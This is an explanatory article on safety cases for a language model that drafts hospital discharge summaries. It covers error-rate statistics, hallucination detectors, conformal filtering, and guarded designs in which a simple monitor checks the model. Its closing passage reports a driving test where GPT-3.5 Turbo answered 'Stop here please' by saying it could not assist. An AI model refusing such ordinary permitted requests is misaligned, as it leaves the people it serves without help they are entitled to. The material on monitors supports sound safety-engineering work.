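The 3/n limit holds only if the tests are independent of each other and representative of real use. Drafts from one ward share its templates, abbreviations and typical patients, so if one goes wrong, others probably will too. Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of drafts from each ward and ρ measures how strongly failures in the same ward go together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the hospital takes 50 drafts from each of 20 wards and ρ is 0.1. Its 1,000 tests are then worth about 170. The limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 1.8%, or from 60 dangerous drafts a year to about 350.

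The assumed value of ρ is similar to the one *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports for closely related questions. This benchmark from Google contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, and those in each family test the same skill with small changes of wording, names or layout. The team put every question to 18 models six times.

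The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The stricter score requires a model to be right 16 times in a row, four times on each question in a family. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 points on the strict score.

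The failures were also far from independent. If each of GPT-6.2 Astra's tries had independently had a 97.8% chance of success, it would have got all 16 right in only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because its failures clustered on a few questions. Across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. Testing each chart once would reveal the consistent failures if the test included the right charts, but would often miss the intermittent ones.

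Rewording a question can also change whether a model answers it correctly. Among the 12 best models, in most families of four reworded questions with any failure, the model failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly every time. Correct results on three similar charts are therefore weak evidence that a model will handle a fourth correctly. Many wrong answers were off by one or had a single wrong element, and a busy reviewer would easily overlook a similar error in a medication list.

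These failure rates do not apply directly to hospital charts. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, whereas a text-based summary tool does not have to read images. Even on text alone, the top nine models met the strict score in only 83% to 97% of families.

Even a perfectly representative test goes out of date when the mix of patients changes. Suppose the tool makes a dangerous error for 2% of transplant patients and 0.1% of other patients. If transplant patients are 1% of admissions, the overall rate is 0.12%. If the hospital takes over a transplant unit and their share rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to 0.29%, even though the model is the same. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that a product's reliability is specific to the environment it is used in,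 and they know of no method for converting a reliability figure from one environment to another.

Changing the model restarts the count of summaries without an error. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that only a long run without failure can restore confidence. If the hospital updates its model every three months, each version drafts about 5,000 summaries. Even if doctors checked every summary and found no errors, the hospital could not show an error rate below 0.06% for any version before replacing it.

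### An absolute target or a human one

Aviation's target is absolute, but many people in medicine ask whether patients are at least as safe as they were with the clinician alone. In an early example of this reasoning, Littlewood and Strigini argued that a moderately dependable surgical robot would often reduce the present risk, because human surgery is quite failure-prone.

Some large trials of AI-assisted care support the human standard. In Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening, which randomly assigned more than 100,000 women, AI helped radiologists read the scans and selected those that needed a second reader. In the final 2026 results, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the group that had standard reading by two radiologists. In a 2025 Penda Health and OpenAI study of almost 40,000 clinic visits in Nairobi, clinicians who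 had a language model checking their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. However, the Swedish system read images, and in Nairobi the model checked the clinician, the reverse of the hospital's arrangement.

The San Francisco study gives the best argument for using a model to draft discharge summaries. The physicians' summaries contained an average of 1.82 errors each, and five errors in the 100 summaries could have caused permanent harm, compared with six for the model. At those rates, 20,000 summaries would contain 1,000 such errors if physicians wrote them and 1,200 if the model drafted them. Reviewers would need to catch only one in six of these errors in the model's drafts to match the physicians' total. Even if reviewers missed 70% of them, 840 would remain, fewer than the physicians' 1,000.

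This argument depends on only 11 errors, so the model's true rate of potentially permanent harm could be anything from a third of the physicians' rate to five times that rate. The reviewers also gave the model's summaries a higher average harm score, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7, although both are low. A conclusive comparison is feasible, although no comparable test could show that a system meets an aviation target. If both rates are really 0.05 per summary, about 6,200 summaries in each group would give an 80% chance of ruling out, with 95% confidence, that the model's rate is more than 0.01 higher.

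More recent results are mixed. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford with Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which physicians rated 88 of 100 unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. They did not rate physician-written summaries for comparison, so the pilot can't show that the model's summaries were at least as safe. HealthDay (2026) reports that on five standardised cases, 30 raters scored notes from 11 AI scribes, which write notes from recorded consultations, below those of 18 human note-takers.

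Systems with the same average error rate can also make different patterns of error. A model may repeat one mistake on every chart of the same kind, whereas doctors' mistakes vary from day to day. A thousand wrong doses of one drug in a month could overwhelm a clinic, even though a thousand errors scattered over a year would give the same annual rate. Adding a second model is only a partial remedy, because both models may fail on the same cases. In one family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Bloomfield and Rushby warn more generally that minor risks may become intolerable when AI replicates them at vast scale.

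Models also make kinds of error that people seldom make, whereas the rest of the health service has learned to catch human errors. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of task hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, and vice versa. This may help an attentive reviewer, because the model's weaknesses differ from the reviewer's. It may equally mean that nobody checks a detail that no doctor would get wrong.

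It also matters who carries the risk. If the tool saves doctors effort but leaves total harm unchanged, the doctors gain and the patients do not, and some patients may be worse off than before. Bloomfield and Rushby regard tolerable risk as a social and political decision that has to consider who bears the risk and who benefits. They cite a judgement that deaths from self-driving cars are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers. If patients feel the same way about discharge summaries, a tool that is only as safe as their doctor will not satisfy them.

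The human standard works best for errors that both doctors and models make often enough to count, such as leaving out follow-up appointments, and poorly for rare errors that can kill. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a summary that lists it as a daily drug can be fatal. No hospital sees enough of these errors to compare its doctors with its model, so hospitals need an absolute limit on the error rate. Testing whole drafts cannot realistically show that the rate is much below one in 10,000, so the hospital has to catch this error in each summary before anyone acts on it.

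## Checking outputs before anyone relies on them

A short rule can catch the methotrexate error in every summary by blocking any line that gives a patient with arthritis the drug more than once a week. Rules like this can check much of a medication list. They can't judge a sentence such as "the patient tolerated the new drug well", so developers check free text with statistical methods, which catch only some errors.

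### Rules for doses, interactions and units

The checking program splits each line into drug, amount, unit and frequency, converts the amounts to common units, and applies its rules. A dose limit catches "levothyroxine 50 mg", because this thyroid drug is dosed in micrograms and the amount is a thousand times too high. For paracetamol, the program has to add up the amounts in all the patient's medicines. Eight 500 mg tablets a day already reach the 4-gram limit, so a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol takes the patient over it. To find interactions, the program looks up every pair of drugs in a table. A patient on 12 drugs has 66 pairs, which the program can check much faster than a doctor could.

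A monitor that checks the model's output against a set of rules is conventional software, so engineers can trace and test each rule. If the monitor reads each line of output correctly and its tables are right, it catches every breach of those rules, whatever caused the model to make it. A safety case can therefore give the monitor more credit than the model.

The rules cannot check lines such as "continue tablets as before", and the program should block any line it cannot read. The rules also need exceptions because some cancer patients take methotrexate on other schedules. With too few exceptions, the program raises so many alarms that doctors stop reading them.

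A wrong dose within the normal range breaks no rule, so the program also has to compare the draft with the pharmacy record. The comparison should find drugs missing from the draft as well as invented ones.

### Retrieval with citation checking

For statements that no table covers, the tool can look for support in the patient's notes:

1. A search program finds relevant passages in the notes and in current guidelines.
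2. The model writes the draft from these passages and cites one for each statement.
3. Another program splits the draft into separate claims.
4. A checking model tests whether the cited passage supports each claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is.
5. The tool marks or removes the claims that fail.

Retrieval alone is not enough, even though documents greatly improved accuracy in MedMeta. In *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation*, He, Yen and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of short facts and asked for a text that contained all of them and nothing else. No model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, managed this in more than 30% of its outputs. When the models could choose which facts to use but could not add any, the best succeeded at most 70% of the time. Newer models probably do better. Training on this skill raised an 8-billion-parameter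 Llama model's average score on the first task from 69.1 to 91.0 out of 100.

The checking in step 4 comes without a guarantee, and its quality varies widely. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) compared checkers on 2,700 responses in which people had marked the unsupported passages. They measured AUROC, the chance that a checker gives a randomly chosen faulty response a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect checker scores 1. MiniCheck, a model built for this purpose, scored 0.663, and LettuceDetect, which marks unsupported words, scored 0.864. LettuceDetect did worst on summaries, scoring 0.746. Asking a language model whether the response was supported scored between 0.418 and 0.728, but Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and a better one might score higher.

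Even a perfect checker would pass a claim whose source is wrong. *LLM Hallucination Detection and Interpretability*, an article from the German safety-engineering institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that large document collections may mix vetted information with outdated or biased material. For example, a checker would pass a withdrawn dose if the source were the withdrawn guideline that recommended it. The search may also find the note in which one doctor started a drug but miss the later note in which another doctor stopped it.

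Sometimes a cited source is on the right subject but does not support the statement. For example, a draft may say that a patient takes warfarin and cite a note that reads "considered starting warfarin". A checker that relies on shared words will probably miss this error.

### Semantic entropy

Another approach needs no source text. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the meaning of its answers varies. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, and then computes

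H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. For a longer text, the program first splits the text into claims and writes questions that each claim would answer.

Suppose the question is how much aspirin a patient should take, and the model's five answers are "81 mg daily", "81 mg once a day", "325 mg daily", "81 mg every day" and "325 mg once a day". Three answers mean one thing and two mean another, so

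H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.67

Five answers with five different meanings would give 1.61, and five that agree would give 0. A hospital with a threshold of 0.4 would flag this line. It would also flag a line where four answers agreed and one differed, which gives 0.50.

The method is weakest on the errors that a model has learned most firmly. If the model learned 325 mg from a faulty template and gives that dose all five times, the entropy is 0, as it would be if all five answers were right. If each answer independently has a 60% chance of being 325 mg, all five agree on it only 8% of the time (0.6⁵). At 95%, this rises to 77%.

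Errors that a model repeats from run to run are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model gave ten identical answers in a row for about 12% of its hallucinations. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next, and do not claim to catch repeated ones.

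If the model always picks the most probable token, as in Burn and colleagues' project, it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question, and the entropy is always 0. The hospital would have to switch randomness back on for this check.

Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks with sentence-length answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the method as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". That looks too optimistic for long documents. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to long answers to medical questions, and its AUROC was only 0.60 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

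### Probes that read a model's activations

Obeso and colleagues did better with a probe, a small classifier that works on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A language model with web search first marked which names, dates and citations in thousands of long answers were invented. The probe then learned to predict these marks from the activations h at each token:

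p = σ(w · h + b)

Training determines the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The probe needs so little computation that it can run while the model generates text.

On the medical questions, this probe scored 0.87, and a version that also trained a LoRA correction scored 0.91. With the threshold set to flag 10% of the correct items, the LoRA version found 71% of the invented ones. If 10 of 1,000 items were wrong, it would find about 7 of them and wrongly flag 99 correct ones, so about one flag in 15 would be right. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for high-stakes use.

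Their probe targets invented facts rather than contradictions of a source, which matter more in a discharge summary. The Grounding Probe that Rathmayr and colleagues published in October 2026 does target such contradictions. A separate "observer" model processes the source, the question and the finished answer, and the probe uses the observer's average activations over the answer. The hospital could therefore keep the same probe when it retrains its own model, or use it with a commercial model whose weights are secret.

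The Grounding Probe scored between 0.879 and 0.894 with four different observers. Combining the best version with LettuceDetect raised the score to 0.924. The probe alone scored between 0.770 and 0.838 on summaries.

All the answers in this test came from models released in 2023. The probe's F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms, was 0.76 overall but about 0.40 for two models that made errors in only about 10% of their answers. A hospital with a better model would need to set its own threshold, and it has no medical results to start from.

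*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) traces another weakness of probes to how models recall facts. A model that has often seen "Barack Obama" near "Chicago" may correctly write that Obama worked there, or wrongly that he was born there. Both sentences draw on the same association, and the model's activations are very similar. Existing detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 on errors that drew on a strong association, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 on other errors. Errors that drew on a strong association made up 16% of the errors of an 8-billion-weight Llama model, but 29% when the question was about a well-known subject, a category that would include common drugs.

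Evidence is mixed on whether probes work on unfamiliar material. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports nearly random performance outside the training data, while Obeso and colleagues had good results on medical questions that were not in their probe's training data. The hospital can find out whether the probe works on its own drafts only by testing it on them.

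### Conformal filtering

A score of 0.9 does not tell a hospital how often a checked draft will still contain an error. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn any score that ranks claims by how reliable they seem into a guarantee, at the price of deleting doubtful claims. The hospital would do the following:

1. Take n drafts from past charts, split them into claims and score each claim.
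2. Have pharmacists mark every claim true or false.
3. For each draft, write down the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if it has none.
4. Sort these n scores from low to high and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the hospital will accept. This is the threshold.
5. In every new draft, delete each claim that scores at or below the threshold.

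The result is

1 − α ≤ P(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

where the upper limit assumes that no two drafts have the same score in step 3. The proof is short. If the new draft comes from the same source as the n old ones, its own highest false score is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions. The chance that it lies at or below the threshold is therefore at least 1 − α, and in that case step 5 deletes every false claim. With 99 drafts and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score.

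The method can remove most of a model's claims. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied it to two models on three sets of 60 questions. With a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of the filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But the filter kept only 4% to 31% of the claims and left 49% to 90% of the answers empty.

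An empty answer counts as a success because it contains nothing false. In the set-up with the most empty answers, only 9.7% of answers had any content, yet at least 2.8% of all answers contained an unsupported claim. More than a quarter of the answers a user would see were therefore faulty, although the method met its 95% target.

Part of the loss came from the small number of marked answers. Rehman and Yeh used 30 at a time, so step 4 gives position 29.45, which rounds up to 30. The threshold is therefore the highest score any false claim received. Their score also measures how closely a claim resembles the retrieved documents, and a false claim can resemble them as closely as a true one. Mohri and Hashimoto kept most of the claims at targets of 80% to 90%.

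In a medication list, deleting a correct line creates an omission, so the tool should leave a visible gap for the doctor to fill.

The guarantee is also an average over all drafts. If transplant patients are 5% of admissions, a 95% guarantee can hold even if every transplant summary contains a false claim. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) proves a version that holds for each group separately, but the hospital then needs enough marked drafts from every group. If α is the permitted failure rate, the formula requires at least 1/α − 1 marked drafts per group, which is 19 for a 95% target and 9,999 for a failure rate of one in 10,000. The hospital therefore still has to check a large number of drafts when even rare errors could be fatal.

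The proof no longer applies if new drafts differ from the marked ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, set the threshold with claims that GPT-4 wrote and applied it to answers from a small Qwen3 model. The share of fully factual answers could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply. Adding enough such claims to the marked set brought factuality back to the target but left many more answers empty. The hospital would have to repeat the marking whenever it retrained its model, and probably when its mix of patients changed.

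### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, offer a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt, including an attacker's. It limits the chance that a tool produces a given text from outside its field, such as tax advice from a medical chatbot. The method uses the main model L and a small guide model G, which its developers train only on text from the field:

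1. L writes an answer y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. The tool accepts y if log₂[L(y | x) / G(y)] ≤ kN, where L(y | x) and G(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to the answer and k sets how strict the test is.
3. If the answer fails, L tries again, up to T times in all. After that the tool declines.

For every prompt x,

P(tool outputs y) ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The tool accepts an output y only when L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Each attempt therefore has at most a 2^(kN) · G(y) chance of producing y, and the chance over T attempts is at most T times that. G never receives the prompt, so rewording the question can't raise this limit.

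Suppose k = 5, with one attempt and a ten-token answer. If the answer is about tax, G might give each token a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. The limit is then 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one in a million billion. If the answer states the wrong dose of aspirin, G might give each token a probability of one in four, because the sentence looks like ordinary medical text. The limit is then 2⁵⁰ × 2⁻²⁰ = 2³⁰, or about a billion, which rules out nothing because no probability can exceed 1. The same sentence with the right dose would have nearly the same limit. Emde and colleagues expect that a guide model often cannot tell a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

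In their medical test, they limited the chance of producing each off-topic test answer to one in 100,000. The tool then wrongly rejected about 15% of genuine medical answers, and its score on a set of biomedical questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. The limit applies to each text separately, and there are so many off-topic texts that the chance of producing at least one of them could be much higher. A hospital might find the limit worthwhile for a chatbot that patients use, but it does little for a tool that only summarizes charts.

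### One wrong line in the medication list

Suppose a draft lists "aspirin 325 mg daily" for a patient whose pharmacy record shows 81 mg daily. The ambulance crew gave a single 325 mg dose on the day of admission, so both numbers are in the notes.

| Check | Does it catch the line? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Citation check | Sometimes | The ambulance note supports "325 mg" but not "daily", so the result depends on how strict the checker is |
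| Semantic entropy | Only if the model wavers | Five identical answers give an entropy of 0 |
| Activation probe | Uncertain | 325 mg is a familiar aspirin dose, and the line resembles a true one |
| Conformal filter | Only if the line scores low | It uses the score of another check, and deleting the line would remove aspirin from the list |
| Domain certification | No | The line is ordinary medical text |
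| Dose, interaction and unit rules | No | Adults do take 325 mg of aspirin, and the unit is correct |
| Comparison with the pharmacy record | Yes | 325 does not equal 81 |

The only dependable check here is a comparison made by a conventional program. A hospital should build this program first and have the model fill in a structured list so that the program can read every line. The other checks are more useful for the narrative part of the summary. For example, if the draft says that a doctor stopped a drug because of bleeding, the pharmacy record may show the date but not the reason, so a citation check or a probe may be the best check available.

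### Whether the checks fail together

Two checks that each miss 20% of errors would together miss 4% if their failures were independent. If they always missed the same errors, the pair would still miss 20%. Rathmayr and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how strongly the errors of different kinds of detector are correlated. Their combination of two detectors outperformed each one alone, so those two do not fail on exactly the same answers.

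However, there is reason to expect different checks to miss many of the same errors. When a model has firmly learned an error, its answers are consistent, so semantic entropy does not detect the error, and its activations are familiar, so a probe may miss it too. Checks also overlap when they use the same model. Rehman and Yeh had each model both write the answers and judge whether their claims were supported, so a misunderstanding could affect both steps. A check that draws on separate information, like the knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used, is less exposed to this problem. But if a mistaken allergy entry has spread through the whole chart, the citation check, the record comparison and the doctor may all accept it.

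The hospital can measure the overlap with a few hundred wrong lines. These should include errors its own model made, errors pharmacists planted in drafts, and faithful copies of mistakes in the chart. Every check has to run on every line, even after another check has caught the error, because otherwise the hospital won't learn what the later checks would have missed.

Suppose two checks each miss 60 of 300 lines. If the failures were independent, about 12 lines would get past both. If 30 do, the second check misses half of the lines that the first misses, compared with a fifth of all lines. The hospital should also calculate this overlap for each kind of error, since a pair of checks may work well on invented drugs and badly on wrong doses.

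The doctor who signs the summary is also a check and belongs in the test. Half the doctors could receive drafts with a note that the automatic checks found no problem, and the other half the same drafts without the note. If the doctors who see the note miss more errors, they are relying partly on the automatic checks instead of reading as carefully, and the hospital can't count the checks and the doctors' review as separate protections.

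## Building a safety case for an adapted model

Provenance records, test results, a program that compares doses and a measured rate of missed errors are useful to the hospital, but none alone establishes that the tool is safe enough to use. A safety case combines such evidence into an argument that other people can inspect and challenge. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. It has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

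### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "fewer than one draft in 100 contains a dangerously wrong dose". Evidence is something people can examine, such as a log of 300 test drafts in which pharmacists found no such dose. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case that the 300 charts were a random sample of the patients the tool will serve. The context is the set of conditions under which the claim should hold, including the model version and the type of patient. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail even though the evidence is genuine, such as all 300 charts having come from two wards.

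Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects a claim to its evidence. Feakins and colleagues found a template for AI cyber risk that went straight from the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack to the test evidence. A reader of such a case cannot tell why the tests should establish the claim.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several types of argument, and the hospital needs at least two of them. The hospital can demonstrate directly that a program compares every dose with the pharmacy record. For the summary's narrative, it can only argue by comparison that the tool does no worse than doctors. Lee and colleagues warn that comparison is a weaker basis, because nobody certified the people or older systems used as the baseline.

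Bloomfield and Rushby want critics to search for defeaters before anyone relies on a case. They call a case indefeasible if no remaining doubt could overturn its conclusion.

### A case for the discharge-summary tool

The hospital's top claim might be that the tool is acceptably safe for drafting discharge summaries for adult inpatients, other than transplant and cancer patients, when a doctor edits and signs each one. "Acceptably safe" needs a definition, and the two parts of the summary need different ones:

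- A dangerously wrong dose may leave the hospital in at most one medication list in 100,000. At 20,000 summaries a year, that is one every five years.
- Serious errors in the narrative may be no more common than in summaries that doctors write unaided.

These limits are only examples. The table sets out the claims that would have to hold beneath the top claim.

| Subject | Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
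|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The summaries used for fine-tuning state nothing that the charts do not support | Pharmacists' corrections, a second reading of a random sample, a record of clinics and dates | A mistake copied through the whole chart looks like a supported fact |
| Model | Fewer than 1 draft in 100 contains a dangerously wrong dose | About 300 independent test drafts without one | The test charts differ from those of next year's patients |
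| Output checks | The monitor blocks every dose that differs from the pharmacy record | A short program, a proof or line-by-line review, tests of every rule | The pharmacy record is itself wrong |
| Clinician | After editing, the narrative has no more serious errors than a doctor's own | Trials with planted errors, a blind comparison with doctors' summaries | Doctors read less carefully once most drafts are right |
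| Monitoring in use | The hospital notices when another sub-claim stops being true, and can switch the tool off in time | Weekly counts, incident reports, a rehearsed shutdown | Family doctors find errors but do not report them |

The weakest part of the safety case is its reliance on the clinician to catch errors. If the narrative gives the wrong diagnosis, only the signing doctor can correct it before it reaches the family doctor, and reviewers in published experiments have missed many errors in drafts. More fine-tuning would not fix this weakness. The hospital could instead have the doctor enter the diagnosis and let the model describe only the course of the stay.

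This follows the usual order in safety engineering, described by Feakins and colleagues, of eliminating a hazard if possible and reducing its risk only if elimination fails. By the same principle, a program that can compare every dose in the medication list with the pharmacy record could copy the doses into the summary without a language model. The hospital needs the model only where the list must include something the pharmacy record lacks, such as the drugs a patient was taking at home, which a doctor may have recorded in free text. The program has nothing to compare those lines with, so the doctor should have to confirm each one.

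### A model inside a guard

In the guarded design of Bloomfield and Rushby, a complex system performs the task, a simpler monitor checks it, and a fallback takes over when a check fails. In the hospital, the model drafts the summary and the monitor compares the medication list with the pharmacy record. If a dose differs, the monitor blocks that line and an ordinary program shows the doctor the pharmacy's entry instead. Recovery comes afterwards, when a pharmacist finds out why the dose was wrong, searches earlier summaries for the same error, and contacts the family doctors who received them.

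The design suits the hospital because the tool has a safe state. If it produces nothing, a doctor spends a few extra minutes writing. An aircraft in flight cannot stop in this way, so its designers need a second system that can take over.

A guard gives strong assurance only if it does not depend on machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a permitted block of airspace. Conventional navigation can determine the drone's position, and conventional guidance can turn it back. Bloomfield and Rushby place less trust in guardrails built into a language model, because these share the model's misreadings.

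Less dependable checks are still useful. Nuclear plants typically have a control system for normal running, a limitation system that returns the plant to its normal range when it drifts out, and an emergency shutdown system. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system, but the limitation system reduces the number of disruptive and expensive shutdowns. In the hospital, citation checks and probes could act like the limitation system by sending doubtful drafts back to the model for another attempt, so that doctors see fewer blocked lines.

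Adelard recommends a similar approach for nuclear sites, in which engineers consider the whole "AI-modulated system", including the people in it, before analysing the hazards of the AI component. Adelard's architecture combines a monitor with ways to recover from faults and failures. The monitor has to restrict the AI enough to keep it safe, but not so much that it stops being useful.

Adelard also says that human operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who recognise the AI's characteristic malfunctions from their symptoms. A doctor who signs ten summaries a week would struggle to do this, because a fault that affects one clinic's charts may show up only across hundreds of drafts. A pharmacist who reviews all the blocked lines every week is much more likely to see the pattern.

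Supervisors can also fail because they misunderstand the situation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the 1989 crash of a Boeing 737-400 at Kegworth in England. A fan blade broke in the left engine and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots shut down the right engine because it supplied the cabin air on the earlier 737s they knew. Several instruments correctly pointed to the left engine, but the pilots held to their explanation, and 47 people died. An alert should therefore show the doctor the facts that conflict with the draft, such as "draft 325 mg, pharmacy 81 mg", because a general warning to check the list leaves a mistaken assumption in place.

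### A monitor that may be perfect

How much a monitor adds to a safety case is a question that Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, answer with a short proof. They call a monitor perfect if it will never miss a failure of the kind it should catch, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain that a real monitor is perfect, so they work with the probability that it is not. Let

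- p_A be the probability that a draft contains a dangerously wrong dose, and
- p_B be the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

Then

P(a wrong dose gets past the monitor) ≤ p_A × p_B

A wrong dose gets through only if the model makes the error and the monitor misses it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so the probability of a wrong dose getting through is at most the probability that the model errs and the monitor is imperfect. Imperfection is a property of the monitor program and does not vary from chart to chart. Once p_A and p_B are known, learning that the monitor is imperfect therefore does not change the probability that the model will err on this draft, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

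If the model makes a dangerous dose error in 1 draft in 100 and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the bound is

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

which meets the limit in the top claim. Two ordinary fallible checks do not allow this multiplication, because a chart that is difficult for one is often difficult for the other.

The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities, not a forecast of one wrong dose every five years. If the monitor is perfect, no wrong dose of this kind will ever get through. If it is imperfect, the proof pessimistically assumes that it misses every error, and 200 wrong doses a year would leave the hospital.

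The bound also depends on several assumptions.

Multiplying p_A by p_B assumes that the model and the monitor share no source of error. Littlewood and Rushby add a term M for failures from shared mechanisms, giving M + p_A × p_B. In the hospital, both the model and the monitor rely on the pharmacy record. Suppose that 1 patient in 1,000 has a dangerously wrong dose in that record and the draft repeats it. M is then 1 in 1,000, or 20 summaries a year, and no improvement to the monitor would reduce it. Doctors writing by hand would probably copy some of the same errors, so the tool would not add all 20, but the top claim would still be false.

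**The estimate of p_B is credible.** Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 plausible for very simple, thoroughly analysed software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. The evidence would include an exact specification, a machine-checked proof that the program meets it, and tests with no failures. A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim of perfection, and the developers must then replace the monitor. With a p_B of 1 in 100, the hospital's bound would be 1 in 10,000, or two wrong doses a year.

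**Doubts about the model and the monitor can be linked.** The proof treats p_A and p_B as known numbers, but in practice they are estimates. An assessor who discovers that the team misunderstood how the pharmacy records weekly drugs will lose confidence in both. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) treat this dependence as a problem that the original proof leaves open. Littlewood and Rushby describe one way around it, which is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. If the hospital is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 1,000, it can be at least 90% confident that the product is below 1 in 100,000.

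**The monitor checks the right thing.** In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and rolled violently. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data and triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked as specified. A hospital monitor that rejected every unusually high dose could similarly block a correct prescription for a rare condition. If it held up the whole summary, the patient might go home without one, so blocking only the disputed line limits the harm from false alarms.

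### A dose and a diagnosis

The proof helps only where a simple program can recognise an error, such as a dose that differs from the record or exceeds a maximum. A diagnosis has no maximum, and comparing it with the notes can miss an error. Suppose a patient arrived breathless, and the doctors considered both pneumonia and heart failure before settling on heart failure. The notes contain both terms, so if the draft says that the patient recovered from pneumonia, a program that searches the notes will find support for it. Whether the sentence is true depends on an X-ray, blood tests, the response to treatment and a doctor's judgement. The hospital could require the diagnosis to match a coded entry in the record, but another sentence in the narrative might still contradict that entry.

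A guard that checked the sentence's meaning would need its own language model. No assessor could call such a guard possibly perfect, so p_B would be 1 and the bound would be no better than the drafting model's error rate. This second model may still catch many errors, but the hospital would have to measure how many.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking AI for outputs that a conventional tool can verify. If a schedule or a piece of software passes an assured checker, it does not matter how the model produced it. The hospital can apply this to parts of the summary beyond the medication list by putting admission dates, laboratory values and procedure names into fields that a program compares with the record. A doctor should write or confirm the remaining judgements.

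The same difficulty arises in cars. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) tried to build a safety argument for vehicles in which a language model turns a driver's spoken request into a steering or speed command. They drew the argument as a diagram of goals and supporting evidence, and had to mark several goals as unfinished. One of these goals concerned the safety monitor, because how it would work was still unclear.

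They also tested an existing research system, Talk2Drive, with four general-purpose models and 30 spoken commands. The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took an average of 1.8 seconds from speech to action. A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in that time. With Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons before answering, the longest delay was 105 seconds. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist with the request. In another run, the speech program lost an entire command to slow down and move right, and the system with Claude Opus 4.5 selected a lane change to the left.

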